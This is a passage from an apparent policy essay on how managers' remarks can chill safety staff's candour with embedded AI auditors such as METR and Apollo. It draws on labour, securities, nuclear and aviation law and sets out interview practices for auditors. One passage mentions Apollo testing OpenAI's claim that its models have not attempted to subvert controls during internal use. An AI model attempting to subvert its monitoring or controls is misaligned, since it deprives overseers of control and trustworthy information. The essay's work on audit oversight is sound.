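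In *FDRLST Media LLC v. National Labor Relations Board* (2022), the Third Circuit set the order aside. It accepted that the Board need not prove intent or actual coercion, because the test is whether the words would tend to coerce a reasonable employee who knew the context. The employees were six writers and editors, the image was absurd, the audience was Domenech's 80,000 followers, and the company had no history of labour conflict. The court said it had never upheld a finding based on an employer's words alone without some sign of such conflict.

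On this reasoning, a joke about auditors becomes riskier for the employer after a disputed dismissal. OpenAI staff would have laughed off such a joke in August 2026 but might reasonably have been alarmed by it in October.

The Third Circuit also thought it significant that no employee was on record as feeling threatened. In cases about candour, this is weak evidence that nobody felt threatened, because someone too frightened to answer an auditor may also be too frightened to complain to the Board. *Words Can Bust My Union*, a law review note, argues that the decision conflicts with the Board's established law on threats made in jest.

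In May 2018, during a union campaign at Tesla's car plant in Fremont, California, a Twitter user asked Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, about unions. Musk replied that nothing was stopping the staff from voting for one, and added, "But why pay union dues & give up stock options for nothing?" The Board decided that employees could take this as a threat to withdraw their stock options if they unionised. Musk later said he was referring to the United Auto Workers' own policy, since its members at other companies didn't receive individual stock.

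In *Tesla, Inc. v. NLRB* (2024), the full Fifth Circuit vacated the Board's order by nine votes to eight. It held that the Board couldn't order anyone to delete speech on a matter of public concern. It called Musk's posts constitutionally protected but assumed, without deciding, that the disputed one broke labour law. The dissenting judges found this incoherent because, in their view, the Constitution stops protecting an employer's words once they become an unlawful threat. They would have upheld the Board's finding. 600 Camp's *Whither Tesla?* (2024) points out that only eight judges joined the opinion and the ninth agreed only with the result, which leaves it unclear what the Board should do next.

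*Tesla* therefore limits the remedy for an unlawful remark but doesn't settle when a remark is unlawful. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Wins Challenge to NLRB Decision on Musk Union Tweet* still calls it a blow to the Board's power over coercive statements, particularly on social media. Neither decision binds the federal appeals court that covers California. But an employer can generally challenge a Board order in any circuit where it does business, so a San Francisco developer might get its case heard elsewhere.

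### What labour law would do for safety staff

These cases all concern union activity, but the Act also protects employees who have no union. In January 2024 a regional director of the Board accused the rocket company SpaceX of illegally dismissing eight employees over an open letter that criticised Musk, its chief executive. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk’s SpaceX illegally fired workers who criticized him, NLRB alleges* (2024), the complaint alleged that managers told staff the employees were dismissed because of the letter, and threatened to dismiss others who acted together. The complaint contains a prosecutor's allegations and is not a ruling.

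Remarks about a past dismissal can thus form part of a case. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three researchers complained in their letter of the "very public manner" in which OpenAI had communicated about them. But OpenAI said it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, and announcing that reason doesn't by itself threaten anyone for acting with colleagues over working conditions.

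Anna would have to show a similar connection to working conditions. If she and two colleagues told an auditor that the four-day schedule had forced them to work through the night, the Act might well protect them. It probably wouldn't protect her if she alone said that the test was too short to detect a dangerous ability.

Her manager has less protection because the Act excludes supervisors, meaning people who use independent judgement in tasks such as hiring, disciplining or directing others. The vice-president could, without breaking this law, tell him in private that a frank answer would end his career.

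One advantage of the Act for a frightened witness is that anyone can file a charge. A Massachusetts man with no connection to The Federalist started the salt-mine case. If somebody else filed, Anna wouldn't have to come forward, at least until the Board needed evidence of what the vice-president said. The Board can order reinstatement and back pay but can't impose punitive damages, and it generally can't hold executives personally liable, as the Los Angeles Times notes.

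### Any action to impede

Financial regulation has a broader prohibition. Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published in the US government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR) as *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, prohibits "any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. Enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement is listed as one example, so the rule isn't limited to contracts. It also doesn't require that anyone has already reported something or suffered for it.

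The SEC first applied the rule to a confidentiality agreement in 2015. KBR, an engineering contractor, had made witnesses in its internal investigations sign a statement warning that they could be disciplined or even fired if they discussed the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC said it knew of no employee whom the statement had kept from contacting it, but it still treated the wording as a violation. KBR settled without admitting a violation. *Rule 21F-17 Violations*, by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the law firm that represented the whistleblower, puts the penalty at $130,000.

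Later settlements extended this approach to other documents. JD Supra describes an order against a broker-dealer as showing no tolerance for policies that could discourage staff from contacting the SEC. Mondaq reports that another employer made departing staff confirm that they had filed no complaint with a federal agency in order to receive separation pay. By the same logic, a manager who asks staff which of them have talked to the SEC may be impeding communication with it, even if he threatens nobody.

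Some cases involved more than documents. In 2017 the SEC settled with HomeStreet, a Seattle bank that had tried to identify a suspected whistleblower after the SEC asked it for information. Someone also suggested to one suspect that the bank might refuse to pay his or her legal costs. This is fairly close to a case about a remark, but the settlement also covered the bank's severance agreements. In 2022 the SEC settled with David Hansen, a co-founder of the private technology company NS8, who had helped to restrict an employee's access to the company's computer systems after the employee alleged that NS8 was misleading investors. Commissioner Hester Peirce dissented because she thought the order did not explain how this had impeded communication with the SEC.

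Her objection would be stronger against a case based only on one ambiguous sentence, but no well-known case is. Most companies settle, so courts have rarely had to decide how broadly "any action" applies. The National Law Review found one decision in which a federal court in New York rejected the argument that the SEC exceeded its powers by applying the rule to any "person".

The rule covers private companies such as OpenAI. Its main limit, as with other securities laws, is that Anna's information would have to concern something like a false statement to investors. It also doesn't cover anything she tells METR.

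### Pressure on a financial auditor

Company law already makes interfering with a company's financial auditors an offence in itself. At companies that must file reports with the SEC, Exchange Act Rule 13b2-2 forbids directors and officers to make materially misleading statements to the accountants who audit the company, or to cause others to make them. It also forbids them, and anyone acting under their direction, to "coerce, manipulate, mislead, or fraudulently influence" those accountants if they knew or should have known that this could make the financial statements materially misleading.

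The second part mainly protects the auditor. When the SEC strengthened the rule in 2003, its examples of improper influence included bribes and threats to cancel an auditor's other contracts. But an officer who told a bookkeeper to give the auditors a false figure could also break the rule, even without speaking to the auditors, because the officer would be causing a misleading statement. A vague remark that led the bookkeeper to leave something out would be much harder to treat as a violation.

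No AI audit law appears to have an equivalent of the accounting rule. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could apply to what a company tells an auditor, but not to a manager who pressures employees to tell the auditor less. A legislature could adapt the accounting rule by forbidding anyone at a developer to coerce or mislead an external auditor, or to pressure an employee into doing so. The accounting rule depends on whether the financial statements could end up wrong, so the legislature would need to choose a test of harm for AI, such as whether the auditor's report could materially understate a risk.

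### Threats before a report and before a hearing

The EU's Whistleblower Directive deals with the problem of timing more directly than US employment law does. Its ban on retaliation covers threats, attempts, coercion and intimidation. Retaliation still has to be a response to a report, but the directive separately requires member states to penalise anyone who hinders or tries to hinder a report, which covers the period before the employee has said anything. The penalties must apply to individuals as well as companies, so a manager could be fined personally.

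The directive leaves the details to national law, and a court would have to decide whether a manager's grumbling amounts to an attempt to hinder reporting. The ban also covers only reports on certain subjects to certain recipients, so discouraging staff from talking to an embedded evaluator wouldn't normally break it.

Criminal law applies once an official proceeding is under way or foreseen. The US witness-tampering statute covers anyone who knowingly intimidates, threatens or "corruptly persuades" another person in order to influence or prevent testimony in an official proceeding, including one before Congress or a federal agency. An attempt is enough, and the proceeding need not have begun. A separate statute makes it a crime to use threats to obstruct a pending agency proceeding or congressional inquiry. The maximum sentence is 20 years for witness tampering and five years for obstruction.

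Intent is hard to prove. In *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court overturned an accounting firm's conviction because the jury instructions didn't require a finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong. The Court also required a connection to a particular proceeding that the accused could foresee. A vice-president who makes a thoughtless joke lacks that intent and usually has no proceeding in mind.

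The federal witness-tampering statute doesn't cover California's lawsuit against OpenAI because it is a state case. But California makes it a crime to knowingly and maliciously dissuade a witness from testifying at any trial, proceeding or inquiry authorised by law. Malice includes a wish to interfere with justice, so OpenAI's managers have good reason to be careful about what they say to colleagues who may have to testify about the Hugging Face attack.

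### Three remarks

The three remarks below are invented. The assessments assume that a vice-president in California makes each remark to a team of safety staff. The European column assumes that the team works in an EU country.

| Remark | As a comment on an auditor | As a comment on the SEC or an EU authority | To someone about to testify |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Remember who pays you" | Probably lawful | Uncertain | A crime only with proof of intent to silence |
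| "Let legal handle METR" | Probably lawful | Probably unlawful if it bars direct contact | Lawful as advice to see a lawyer, but not as a corrupt attempt to suppress testimony |
| "People who talk to regulators don't last here" | No clear violation if "METR" replaces "regulators" | Probably unlawful | Probably a crime if the speaker meant to deter the witness |

Whether it is unlawful for a manager to say "Remember who pays you" depends almost entirely on context. The day before an SEC interview, it could count as an action to impede communication with the agency, and after a recent dismissal it would sound more like a threat. But it can also be a clumsy appeal to loyalty, so a regulator would probably want other evidence too. In a union campaign, the Board might act on the remark, since it reminds employees of their dependence on the employer, which was central to *Gissel*.

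"Let legal handle METR" is an ordinary instruction about who speaks for the company. It may keep the auditor from the most useful witnesses, but no US law clearly gives staff a right to talk to a private auditor. The result changes if the vice-president says "Let legal handle the SEC" and means that nobody else may contact it, because that order, though spoken, resembles KBR's written approval requirement. If he says the same about the attorney general, he may have made a rule that California's laws forbid.

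A blanket ban on talking to outsiders may also be unlawful. The Board also found that Tesla had broken the law by making employees sign a statement that it was "never OK to communicate with the media" about the company. The Fifth Circuit dissenters noted that Tesla didn't contest that finding. "Let legal handle METR" might be unlawful for the same reason if it stopped ordinary employees from discussing their own working conditions.

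"People who talk to regulators don't last here" is a threat under the *Gissel* reasoning, even though it is phrased as an observation, because the company decides who lasts. The remark would probably violate the SEC's rule if staff had information about a possible securities violation, whether or not anyone kept quiet as a result. In Europe it could be an attempt to hinder reports. Under California's employment laws it would be most useful as evidence. If the company later dismissed someone who had gone to the attorney general, the remark would make it harder for the company to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway.

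If the vice-president says "People who talk to METR don't last here", most of these rules no longer apply, even though staff may be more likely to meet an embedded evaluator than any other outsider. In the post that KJZZ quoted, Balesni described the closest real example, a remark about "speaking too much" to safety organisations. Even if his account is exact, the remark explained a decision the company had already made, so he would probably have to challenge the dismissal instead of the remark.

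### The employer's right to speak

Executives have a legitimate interest in talking openly about auditors. A head of research may believe that METR misread an experiment, and staff are better off hearing the argument than guessing at it. The Third Circuit said that when an employer has done nothing but speak, labour law must be read narrowly to cover only true threats. The First Amendment would limit any new law on remarks about auditors in a similar way.

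The U.S. Supreme Court reasonably answered the complaint that such limits are too vague. It said that an employer controls the relationship with its staff and knows it best, so it can make its views known without coming close to a threat. An executive who says "I think METR's report is wrong" conveys at least as much of their opinion as one who says "people who talk to METR don't last here", so a ban on threats over contact with auditors would suppress very little worth saying.

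The remedy could also be a notice to staff instead of deletion. The Board has long required employers that break the law to post such notices, and the Fifth Circuit objected to deletion because the cure for bad speech is more speech. A notice saying that employees may answer auditors truthfully would help Anna more than deleting a post she has already read, though a company might argue that the state was forcing it to speak.

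A law broad enough to prohibit "remember who pays you" would be harder to justify. It would also prohibit ordinary talk about loyalty and budgets, and cautious lawyers might respond by telling managers not to mention auditors at all, which would prevent managers from reassuring staff. Any rule narrow enough to be worth having would still allow the vice-president's joke about new friends.

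## How interviews can protect candour, and how chilling is detected

The vice-president's joke about new friends was lawful, so Anna can't ask a court to undo its effect. What she tells the auditor now depends largely on how the auditor and the company arrange the interview. US nuclear and aviation regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. They have also had to detect when staff have stopped speaking up, which is harder because frightened and contented employees can both tell an inspector very little.

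### Private interviews and the choice of witnesses

In a private interview, an employee talks to the auditor with no manager or company lawyer in the room. At US nuclear plants, a federal regulation (10 CFR 19.15) lets inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) consult workers privately as far as they think a thorough inspection requires. During an inspection, any worker may also privately tell an inspector about a condition they believe led to a violation. A related rule gives the NRC's resident inspectors the same access as regular plant employees and forbids plant staff to warn each other that an inspector has arrived. Altman promised AI evaluators similar access in September 2026, but a plant owner can't later narrow the NRC's access by negotiation.

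Unlike the NRC's inspectors, AI auditors cannot demand private interviews with staff. On 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR proposed that developers allow such interviews, according to CNA. METR also asked for timely publication and for openness about redactions and limits on access. These requests support each other. An auditor who can disclose limits on access can tell readers when a developer refuses an interview, and an employee has more reason to speak if the findings will appear before the model is obsolete.

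An interview isn't private if the employer can find out about it in other ways. A manager may see the appointment in a shared calendar, or recognise Anna's information in the report. At OpenAI, Apollo's formal conversations with staff must go on record, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). A record protects both sides if they later disagree about what an employee said, as happened to Korbak. But if managers can read it, the conversation doesn't stay private. An auditor could keep the record and show it to the company only in a formal dispute.

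The auditor also needs to choose the witnesses, since a company that chooses them can, without telling anyone to lie, leave out the engineer who ran the shortened test. Apollo may talk only to employees OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest candidates, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Transluce can also speak only to researchers OpenAI has approved, according to Mother Jones. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors "seem to really be allowed to talk to employees", in a story carried by Boise State Public Radio. She thinks interviews matter because employees point out what an assessor has missed.

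An auditor who is free to choose interviewees may still choose the wrong people, because an organisation chart doesn't show who was in the laboratory when the tests stopped. The auditor could ask every witness who else knows about the matter, then interview some of the people they name and some they don't. The auditor could also pick a few people at random from the list of those with access to the test results. If colleagues ask why the auditor wanted to see them, these people can say they were chosen at random.

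### Interviewing everyone and asking anonymously

If an auditor interviews a whole team, nobody can tell from the schedule who had something to report. Human resources consultants do the same when they assess a troubled workplace. Mondaq's *Why Neutrality Matters In Workplace Assessments* recommends inviting everyone in the area under review, mainly so that the assessor hears every perspective. If time or money rules that out, it recommends inviting a representative group, because an assessor who hears only from leaders, long-serving staff or known complainants will get a skewed picture.

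Interviewing everyone on a team of 40 for 45 minutes each would take 30 hours, which one evaluator could fit into a week or two. At a company with thousands of employees, the interviews would have to be limited to certain teams. Interviewing everyone also protects sources less than it seems to, because it hides who volunteered information but not who had it. If the report mentions a test cut from ten days to four and only two people knew about the cut, those two remain the only suspects despite the other 38 interviews.

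The way the auditor announces the interviews also affects candour. Mondaq warns that staff who are told too little about the purpose will gossip and worry, while those told too much may think that only one subject is welcome. If METR announced that it wanted to "confirm that testing was adequate", Anna would know which answer to give. It could avoid this by writing, "METR wants to hear how the team tested the model, good and bad."

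Anonymous surveys reach more people than interviews, cost less, and are the usual way to measure fear of speaking openly. An auditor can ask whether staff have held something back from an outsider, and whether they expect to suffer for being frank. In a small team, though, a free-text comment can identify its writer, and employees who distrust the company may not believe the survey is anonymous.

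Statisticians have had a partial answer to that distrust since the 1960s. Suppose 40 employees each secretly toss a coin. Those who get heads answer "yes" regardless of the truth, and those who get tails say truthfully whether they have withheld something from an auditor, so a "yes" doesn't reveal that any particular person withheld something. If 24 people answer "yes", about 20 of them probably got heads. The other four come from the roughly 20 who answered truthfully, which suggests that about 20% of the team has withheld something. With so few people, chance could easily shift that estimate by 15 percentage points up or down, so the method works better for a whole research division than for a single team.

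### Permission, lawyers and later checks

Staff don't have to guess what they may say if their employer gives them written permission in advance. A useful permission would name the auditor, list the few subjects that are off limits, and state that staff won't be punished for opinions or honest mistakes. The dismissed OpenAI researchers asked for such rules. Anthropic does part of this by generally encouraging staff to talk to METR, with some categories off limits.

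Nuclear plant owners must post an NRC notice telling workers that they may take safety concerns to the regulator and that the law protects them if they do. Workers hear about the right from the body that enforces it. Permission that comes only from the employer is weaker because the employer can change it or decide afterwards that a particular answer fell outside it. Permission also fails if it only lists people, because an engineer who isn't on OpenAI's approved list might reasonably read the list as an instruction to stay away.

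Anna's own lawyer could tell her whether the test counts as a secret and whether any statute protects her answer. The company's lawyer can't do this reliably, because that lawyer's duty is to the company, which can usually decide to disclose what she said. A lawyer who represents several witnesses might also pass what Anna said to her manager. The NRC's rules on interviews under subpoena (10 CFR 19.18) let each witness bring a lawyer, but officials may exclude one who represents multiple interests if they have concrete evidence that the lawyer's presence would obstruct the investigation.

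Few engineers will hire a lawyer for a 45-minute interview. A developer could pay into a fund that an outside body manages, so that staff can get an hour of legal advice without telling the company. This would help most in formal inquiries and hardly at all with informal questions, such as one from a METR researcher in the corridor.

Independent counsel sometimes run the inquiry themselves. After the dispute over Altman's removal in November 2023, OpenAI's board had the law firm WilmerHale review what had happened. OpenAI announced in March 2024 that the firm had held dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI, the firm found a breakdown of trust between Altman and the earlier board but no conduct that mandated his removal. The review reportedly gave employees no way to share information in confidence.

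That lack mattered more than it would have at most companies. According to Transformer, 95% of OpenAI's staff had signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Altman. An employee with something unflattering to add would have had to contradict nearly all of their colleagues and a chief executive who was already back in his job. Hiring an outside firm didn't solve this. OpenAI announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline along with the findings, too late for the review.

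The last safeguard is to check later whether witnesses have been penalised. Six and twelve months after the interviews, someone outside the management line compares the witnesses' pay rises, projects and computing time with those of similar colleagues, and asks the witnesses in private how their managers have treated them. A stronger version is to review proposed disciplinary action before it takes effect. In 2009 the NRC ordered the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, to do this for nuclear staff, and to consider how the action was likely to affect other people's willingness to raise concerns. Such a review at OpenAI would have had to consider what Korbak's colleagues would conclude from his dismissal.

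Later checks are poor at catching small penalties. If the company gives three witnesses less computing time than their colleagues, the difference could be due to chance. The checks also have to continue after the auditor leaves. Apollo's team will be at OpenAI for four months, so it may be gone before the next performance reviews.

### Why hearing nothing is weak evidence

An auditor who has interviewed six people and heard of no serious problem will be tempted to conclude that there isn't one. How far that conclusion holds depends on how readily the six would have spoken. Suppose the auditor begins by thinking that there is a 30% chance of a serious problem, that all six would know about it, and that each would mention it with probability q, independently of the others. Nobody reports a problem that doesn't exist. After six silent interviews, the chance that there is a problem is

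0.3(1 − q)^6 ÷ [0.3(1 − q)^6 + 0.7].

| How willing the six are to speak | Chance that all stay silent about a real problem | Chance of a problem after six silent interviews |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0.5 for each | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| q = 0.1 for each | 53% | 19% |
| An even chance that all six are at 0.9 or all six at 0.1 | 27% | 10% |

Silence from willing witnesses almost rules out a problem, but silence from frightened ones lowers the auditor's estimate of the chance of a problem only from 30% to 19%, although the interview notes might look identical. The third row covers a team that may or may not have taken a joke as a warning. Its average willingness to speak is also 0.5, but an auditor who used that average would estimate the remaining risk at 0.7% when it is really about 10%.

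More interviews don't help much if the same remark has frightened everyone. It is more useful to estimate q, the chance that someone who knows about a problem will mention it, and an auditor can do this by asking about something it already knows. Suppose METR has logs showing that a test ended early. Without mentioning the logs, it asks six people who knew about this how testing went, and none of them brings it up. If METR had thought q equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.1, it should now be about 97% sure that q is 0.1, because silence from all six is 34 times as likely at the lower figure. It should then treat their silence about other problems as weak evidence that there are none.

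The test can mislead if the six thought the early finish was trivial or assumed METR already knew about it. The auditor should choose a fact that any candid colleague would mention, and should ask again more directly before drawing a conclusion. The auditor must not let the company use the results to work out who said what.

Comparing answers given in different settings is a simpler check. If 35% of a team write anonymously that testing was too short but only 5% say so in interviews, the difference is a rough measure of how much people are holding back. Other signs are more ambiguous. Staff may stop signing their complaints, several witnesses may use the same phrase, or people who used to answer technical questions may start referring those questions to a manager. New confidentiality training could produce the last two without anyone being afraid.

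### The NRC's letter to Watts Bar

The NRC's 1996 policy statement on the freedom of nuclear employees to raise concerns describes a safety-conscious work environment, in which management encourages employees to raise safety concerns, reviews them promptly, resolves them according to their importance and tells employees the outcome. The statement is not binding, but retaliation against people who raise concerns violates NRC regulations. When the NRC concludes that staff at a plant no longer feel free to speak, it can send the owner a "chilled work environment" letter and publish it.

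TVA received such a letter about its Watts Bar plant in Tennessee on 23 March 2016. In November 2015, while the plant's first reactor was starting up, the water level rose out of control in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates pressure in the cooling system. Control room operators had concerns about how management was running the work, and the NRC looked into whether they felt able to raise them. It concluded that the operations department had a chilled work environment, because operators believed they were not free to raise safety concerns through every available channel without fear of retaliation. The NRC was also worried about pressure on the control room from managers outside it.

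The NRC measured the chill mainly by interviewing operators. Its dedicated inspection procedure for such cases uses individual interviews and focus groups, in which inspectors ask whether people would raise a concern, with whom, and whether they know of anyone who suffered for doing so. The NRC based its letter on what operators perceived, so it didn't have to identify a manager who had meant to silence anybody or prove that TVA had punished someone. This is the right test for a chilling effect, since operators who expect retaliation keep quiet whether or not they are right. But perceptions can also come from a bitter dispute over shifts or pay, so inspectors have to ask what caused them.

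The 2016 letter imposed no fine, but it required TVA's managers to explain in public how they would repair the situation, and it showed the operators that somebody outside the plant had believed them. In July 2017 TVA accepted a binding NRC order to improve the work environment across its nuclear plants. The order also dealt with TVA's failure to comply fully with the 2009 order on reviewing discipline. TVA had therefore produced a chilled department while already under instructions to protect candour, and the 2016 letter alone did not resolve the problem.

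In November 2020, five years after the start-up, the NRC proposed a penalty of $903,471 over the event and its aftermath. The alleged violations included giving the NRC incomplete or inaccurate information about the start-up. The letter had come within about four months of the start-up, which suggests that a regulator can detect fear much faster than it can prove wrongdoing.

No public body can send an AI developer a comparable letter. The closest substitute would be a published finding by an embedded evaluator that staff seem afraid to talk. METR could probably publish one about Anthropic, whose terms let it publish assessments of the company's practices. OpenAI's assessors examine narrower subjects, but Apollo could at least say that guarded answers in interviews had limited its conclusions.

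### Boeing's survey and what followed

Aviation offers a closer parallel to AI safety staff, because some Boeing employees check the company's designs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which lacks the staff to do all the work itself. These employees owe the FAA an honest judgement, but Boeing pays their salaries and sets the delivery dates.

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its employees who were authorised to do certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. Of those who replied, 39% perceived potential undue pressure and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it, according to the House Transportation Committee, which later investigated Boeing's 737 MAX. The survey therefore detected a chill about two years before the first of two MAX crashes, which together killed 346 people. It covered certification work in general, so it doesn't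 show that fear of reporting caused the crashes. The 29% figure may also be too low, since people who fear the consequences of reporting may avoid a company survey too.

Boeing owned the survey, and the public learned the figures only in 2019, after both crashes. An AI developer could likewise survey its safety staff, find that a third of them are afraid to talk to auditors, and keep the result to itself. The auditor should therefore run the survey, or at least have the right to see the raw results and publish the totals.

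Congress responded to the crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The Act bars employees of companies like Boeing from interfering with colleagues who do the FAA's work, and they can face a civil penalty if they do. This personal liability was the more important change, because the FAA had already proposed fining Boeing $1.25 million before the Act passed, over pressure by managers at its South Carolina plant. The Act also treats conflicting duties as interference, which would cover a manager who assigns so much other work that nobody can finish the inspection.

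The Act's definition covers remarks only if they are "blatant or egregious", such as threats or beratement, and a reasonable person would think the speaker intended them as improper influence. The vice-president's joke would not meet that definition. But the Act still goes further than anything in AI law, because it protects people while they are checking, even if they haven't reported a violation.

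The same Act created a panel of experts, which reported in February 2024 after conducting more than 250 interviews and reviewing over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. The panel found a disconnect between senior managers and the rest of the staff on safety culture. Employees doubted that Boeing's reporting channels would be open and free of retaliation. The panel thought Boeing had reduced the opportunities for interference by changing who managed the employees working for the FAA. But it found that retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and the rankings that decide whom Boeing lays off first.

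Changing who supervises a safety engineer helps less if her old boss still influences her pay. An AI developer could apply this by keeping the executive responsible for a launch out of pay, equity and redundancy decisions for anyone who gave evidence about that launch. The panel's work also shows that large-scale interviews can find problems that documents don't reveal. Boeing had policies, training and a hotline, which would probably have impressed a reviewer who read only the documents.

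### Bank examiners and the powers that auditors lack

According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compared METR's access, when announcing it, to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits as far as daily contact with staff is concerned, since a resident examiner learns who knows what, hears about problems before they reach a formal report, and meets junior staff whom no committee would call.

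The legal position of bank examiners is quite different from that of AI auditors. Examiners of US national banks can question a bank's officers and agents under oath. Federal banking agencies can issue subpoenas, and anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination can go to prison for up to five years. Federal law also forbids insured banks to retaliate against employees who give a banking agency information about a possible violation, gross mismanagement, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A bank can also show its regulator legally privileged documents without losing the privilege against others, while METR's terms at Anthropic exclude privileged material.

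METR has none of these powers. It can't put Anna under oath or stop Anthropic from asking it to leave. But it understands the models, and staff may find it less frightening than a body that can prosecute. An employee who is worried about being wrong might tell METR something she wouldn't tell a regulator under oath.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag that the comparison with bank examiners works against Anthropic. He says large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and processes examined over decades, while six people at an AI developer will spend most of their time keeping up with documents. If he is right, interviews are among the first things an overstretched team will cut, because a conversation takes an hour and a document can be read later. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in the same article, calls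 Anthropic's decision exactly the kind of transparency people have been asking for. Both can be right about a first placement. But METR's silence about a subject may only mean that its six researchers had no time to look at it.

Banking also shows that examiners can stop speaking up. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York at its request and found that its staff deferred too much to the banks and were reluctant to disagree with their superiors. Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner placed at Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded meetings there and with her colleagues. The New York Fed fired her in 2012. She claimed it fired her because she refused to soften a finding, which it denied, and a court dismissed her lawsuit without deciding who was right. Rotation is supposed to prevent examiners from growing too close to the banks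 they examine, but it also removes the person whom staff have learned to trust.

AI evaluators depend on the developers they assess far more than the New York Fed depended on the banks it supervised. An evaluator who expects to lose access for publishing a finding that staff don't feel free to speak may well decide that the evidence is too weak.

### What AI developers have accepted

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (30 September 2026) proposes building an evaluation around a developer's safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or falsify. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. It calls its principles a minimal starting point and says many draw on auditing practice in other high-stakes industries.

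Testing a company's claims gives the auditor a reason to interview particular people. For example, Apollo is testing OpenAI's claim that models have not attempted to subvert controls during internal use. The employees who read the monitoring system's alerts would know about any suspicious cases, so Apollo can explain why it needs to interview them. But this approach doesn't make anyone answer for claims the company never made. If OpenAI doesn't claim that its tests ran for as long as planned, Anna's information has no obvious place in the report.

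The table shows what Anthropic has accepted for METR and what OpenAI has accepted for its assessors, based on what the companies and evaluators have made public.

| Practice | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Private conversations | Yes, no manager has to attend | With approved staff, and formal conversations go on record |
| Auditor chooses the witnesses | Largely | No, but Apollo can suggest names and assessors can ask for others |
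| Interviewing whole teams | Not announced | Not announced |
| Anonymous surveys about candour | An example in the EU code it signed | An example in the EU code it signed |
| Advance permission for staff | General encouragement with closed categories | A list of approved employees |
| Independent lawyers for witnesses | Not announced | Not announced |
| Later checks for retaliation | Not announced | Not announced |

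Anthropic has accepted more, but both companies have concentrated on access and announced nothing about what happens to witnesses after an interview. The omission barely affects evaluators' own work, which may be why negotiators on both sides have given it less attention. Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House accord, but Reuters points out that it doesn't specify how the independent evaluations should work, and none of the three appears to have published terms for staff interviews.

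OpenAI's arrangement with its evaluators was already in dispute by early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI was not giving its evaluators the access it had promised, and that it had interpreted the evaluation as covering only one part of a model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, transcripts, monitors and staff, and could ask for more. He was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued. According to Infobae, neither man identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Nightingale's researchers expect Apollo to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

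Meinke was using a right that Apollo Research had negotiated. OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and regards it as essential to the pilot. Chen was entitled to answer Meinke, but many of the people Apollo wants to question work under Chen, and they have now seen him publicly rebuke the man whose team will question them. Chen didn't tell anyone to hold back, and he could easily tell his staff in writing that the quarrel doesn't affect what they may say.

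### What a leader can do after a bad remark

A leader who has made a remark like the vice-president's can try to repair the damage. In the earlier calculation, the joke raised Anna's estimate of the chance of retaliation from 1% to 5%, and she keeps quiet when her estimate is above about 1.7%. Even a correction that halved her estimate to 2.5% would leave her silent.

The correction works better if it also makes speaking more worthwhile. If the vice-president promises to repeat any test the auditor finds inadequate, Anna might value a candid answer at 8% of a year's pay instead of 5%, which would raise her break-even point to about 2.7%. At an estimated risk of 2.5%, she would then speak, although neither the promise nor the halved risk would have been enough alone.

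A written correction should repeat the remark and withdraw it. The vice-president could write, "On Monday I joked about people making friends with the auditors. I was annoyed about the report, and I was wrong to say it." Staff could later show this to a court or to his own boss. Writing "Some of you may have misunderstood me" would blame the listeners. Because a written correction also tells people about the joke who never heard it, he may do better to speak to each listener individually if only five were in the room, as long as he then gives the whole team written permission to talk to the auditors.

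That permission needs to name the auditor and the subject. "Anyone on this team may tell METR how long we tested the model, and whether they think it was long enough" covers what Anna is afraid to say, while "We value openness" is too vague to help her. In the surgical experiment described earlier, far more students challenged a surgeon who had invited their opinions, which suggests that explicit encouragement can have a large effect within minutes. But those students had little to lose, and the surgeon had made no earlier remark that might discourage them. Permission from someone above the vice-president would be more convincing, since Anna's doubt is about him.

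Staff will learn most from how the company treats people who have already spoken. But praising a witness in public exposes her, and a promotion may look like a reward for saying the right thing. Managers can avoid this by speaking first. If the vice-president tells the auditor in front of his team that he set the four-day schedule himself, he removes most of the risk from Anna's answer, because she is no longer revealing anything. He can also hand decisions about her pay and projects to someone else for the next year.

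None of this works quickly after a disputed dismissal. thezvi thinks OpenAI's treatment of the three researchers, justified or not, may have a chilling effect on contact with the new assessors. If colleagues ask what happened to Korbak, OpenAI can't answer them with an apology for a joke. It would have to explain the rule he broke, or show over a year or more that people who deal openly with Apollo and METR keep their jobs, projects and computing time.

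Auditors should also check whether the repair worked. If METR learns of a remark that could discourage candour, it can treat answers from the following weeks as provisional and put the same questions to the same people a few months later. If several of them then add details they had left out, METR will learn more about the model and roughly how much the remark had suppressed.
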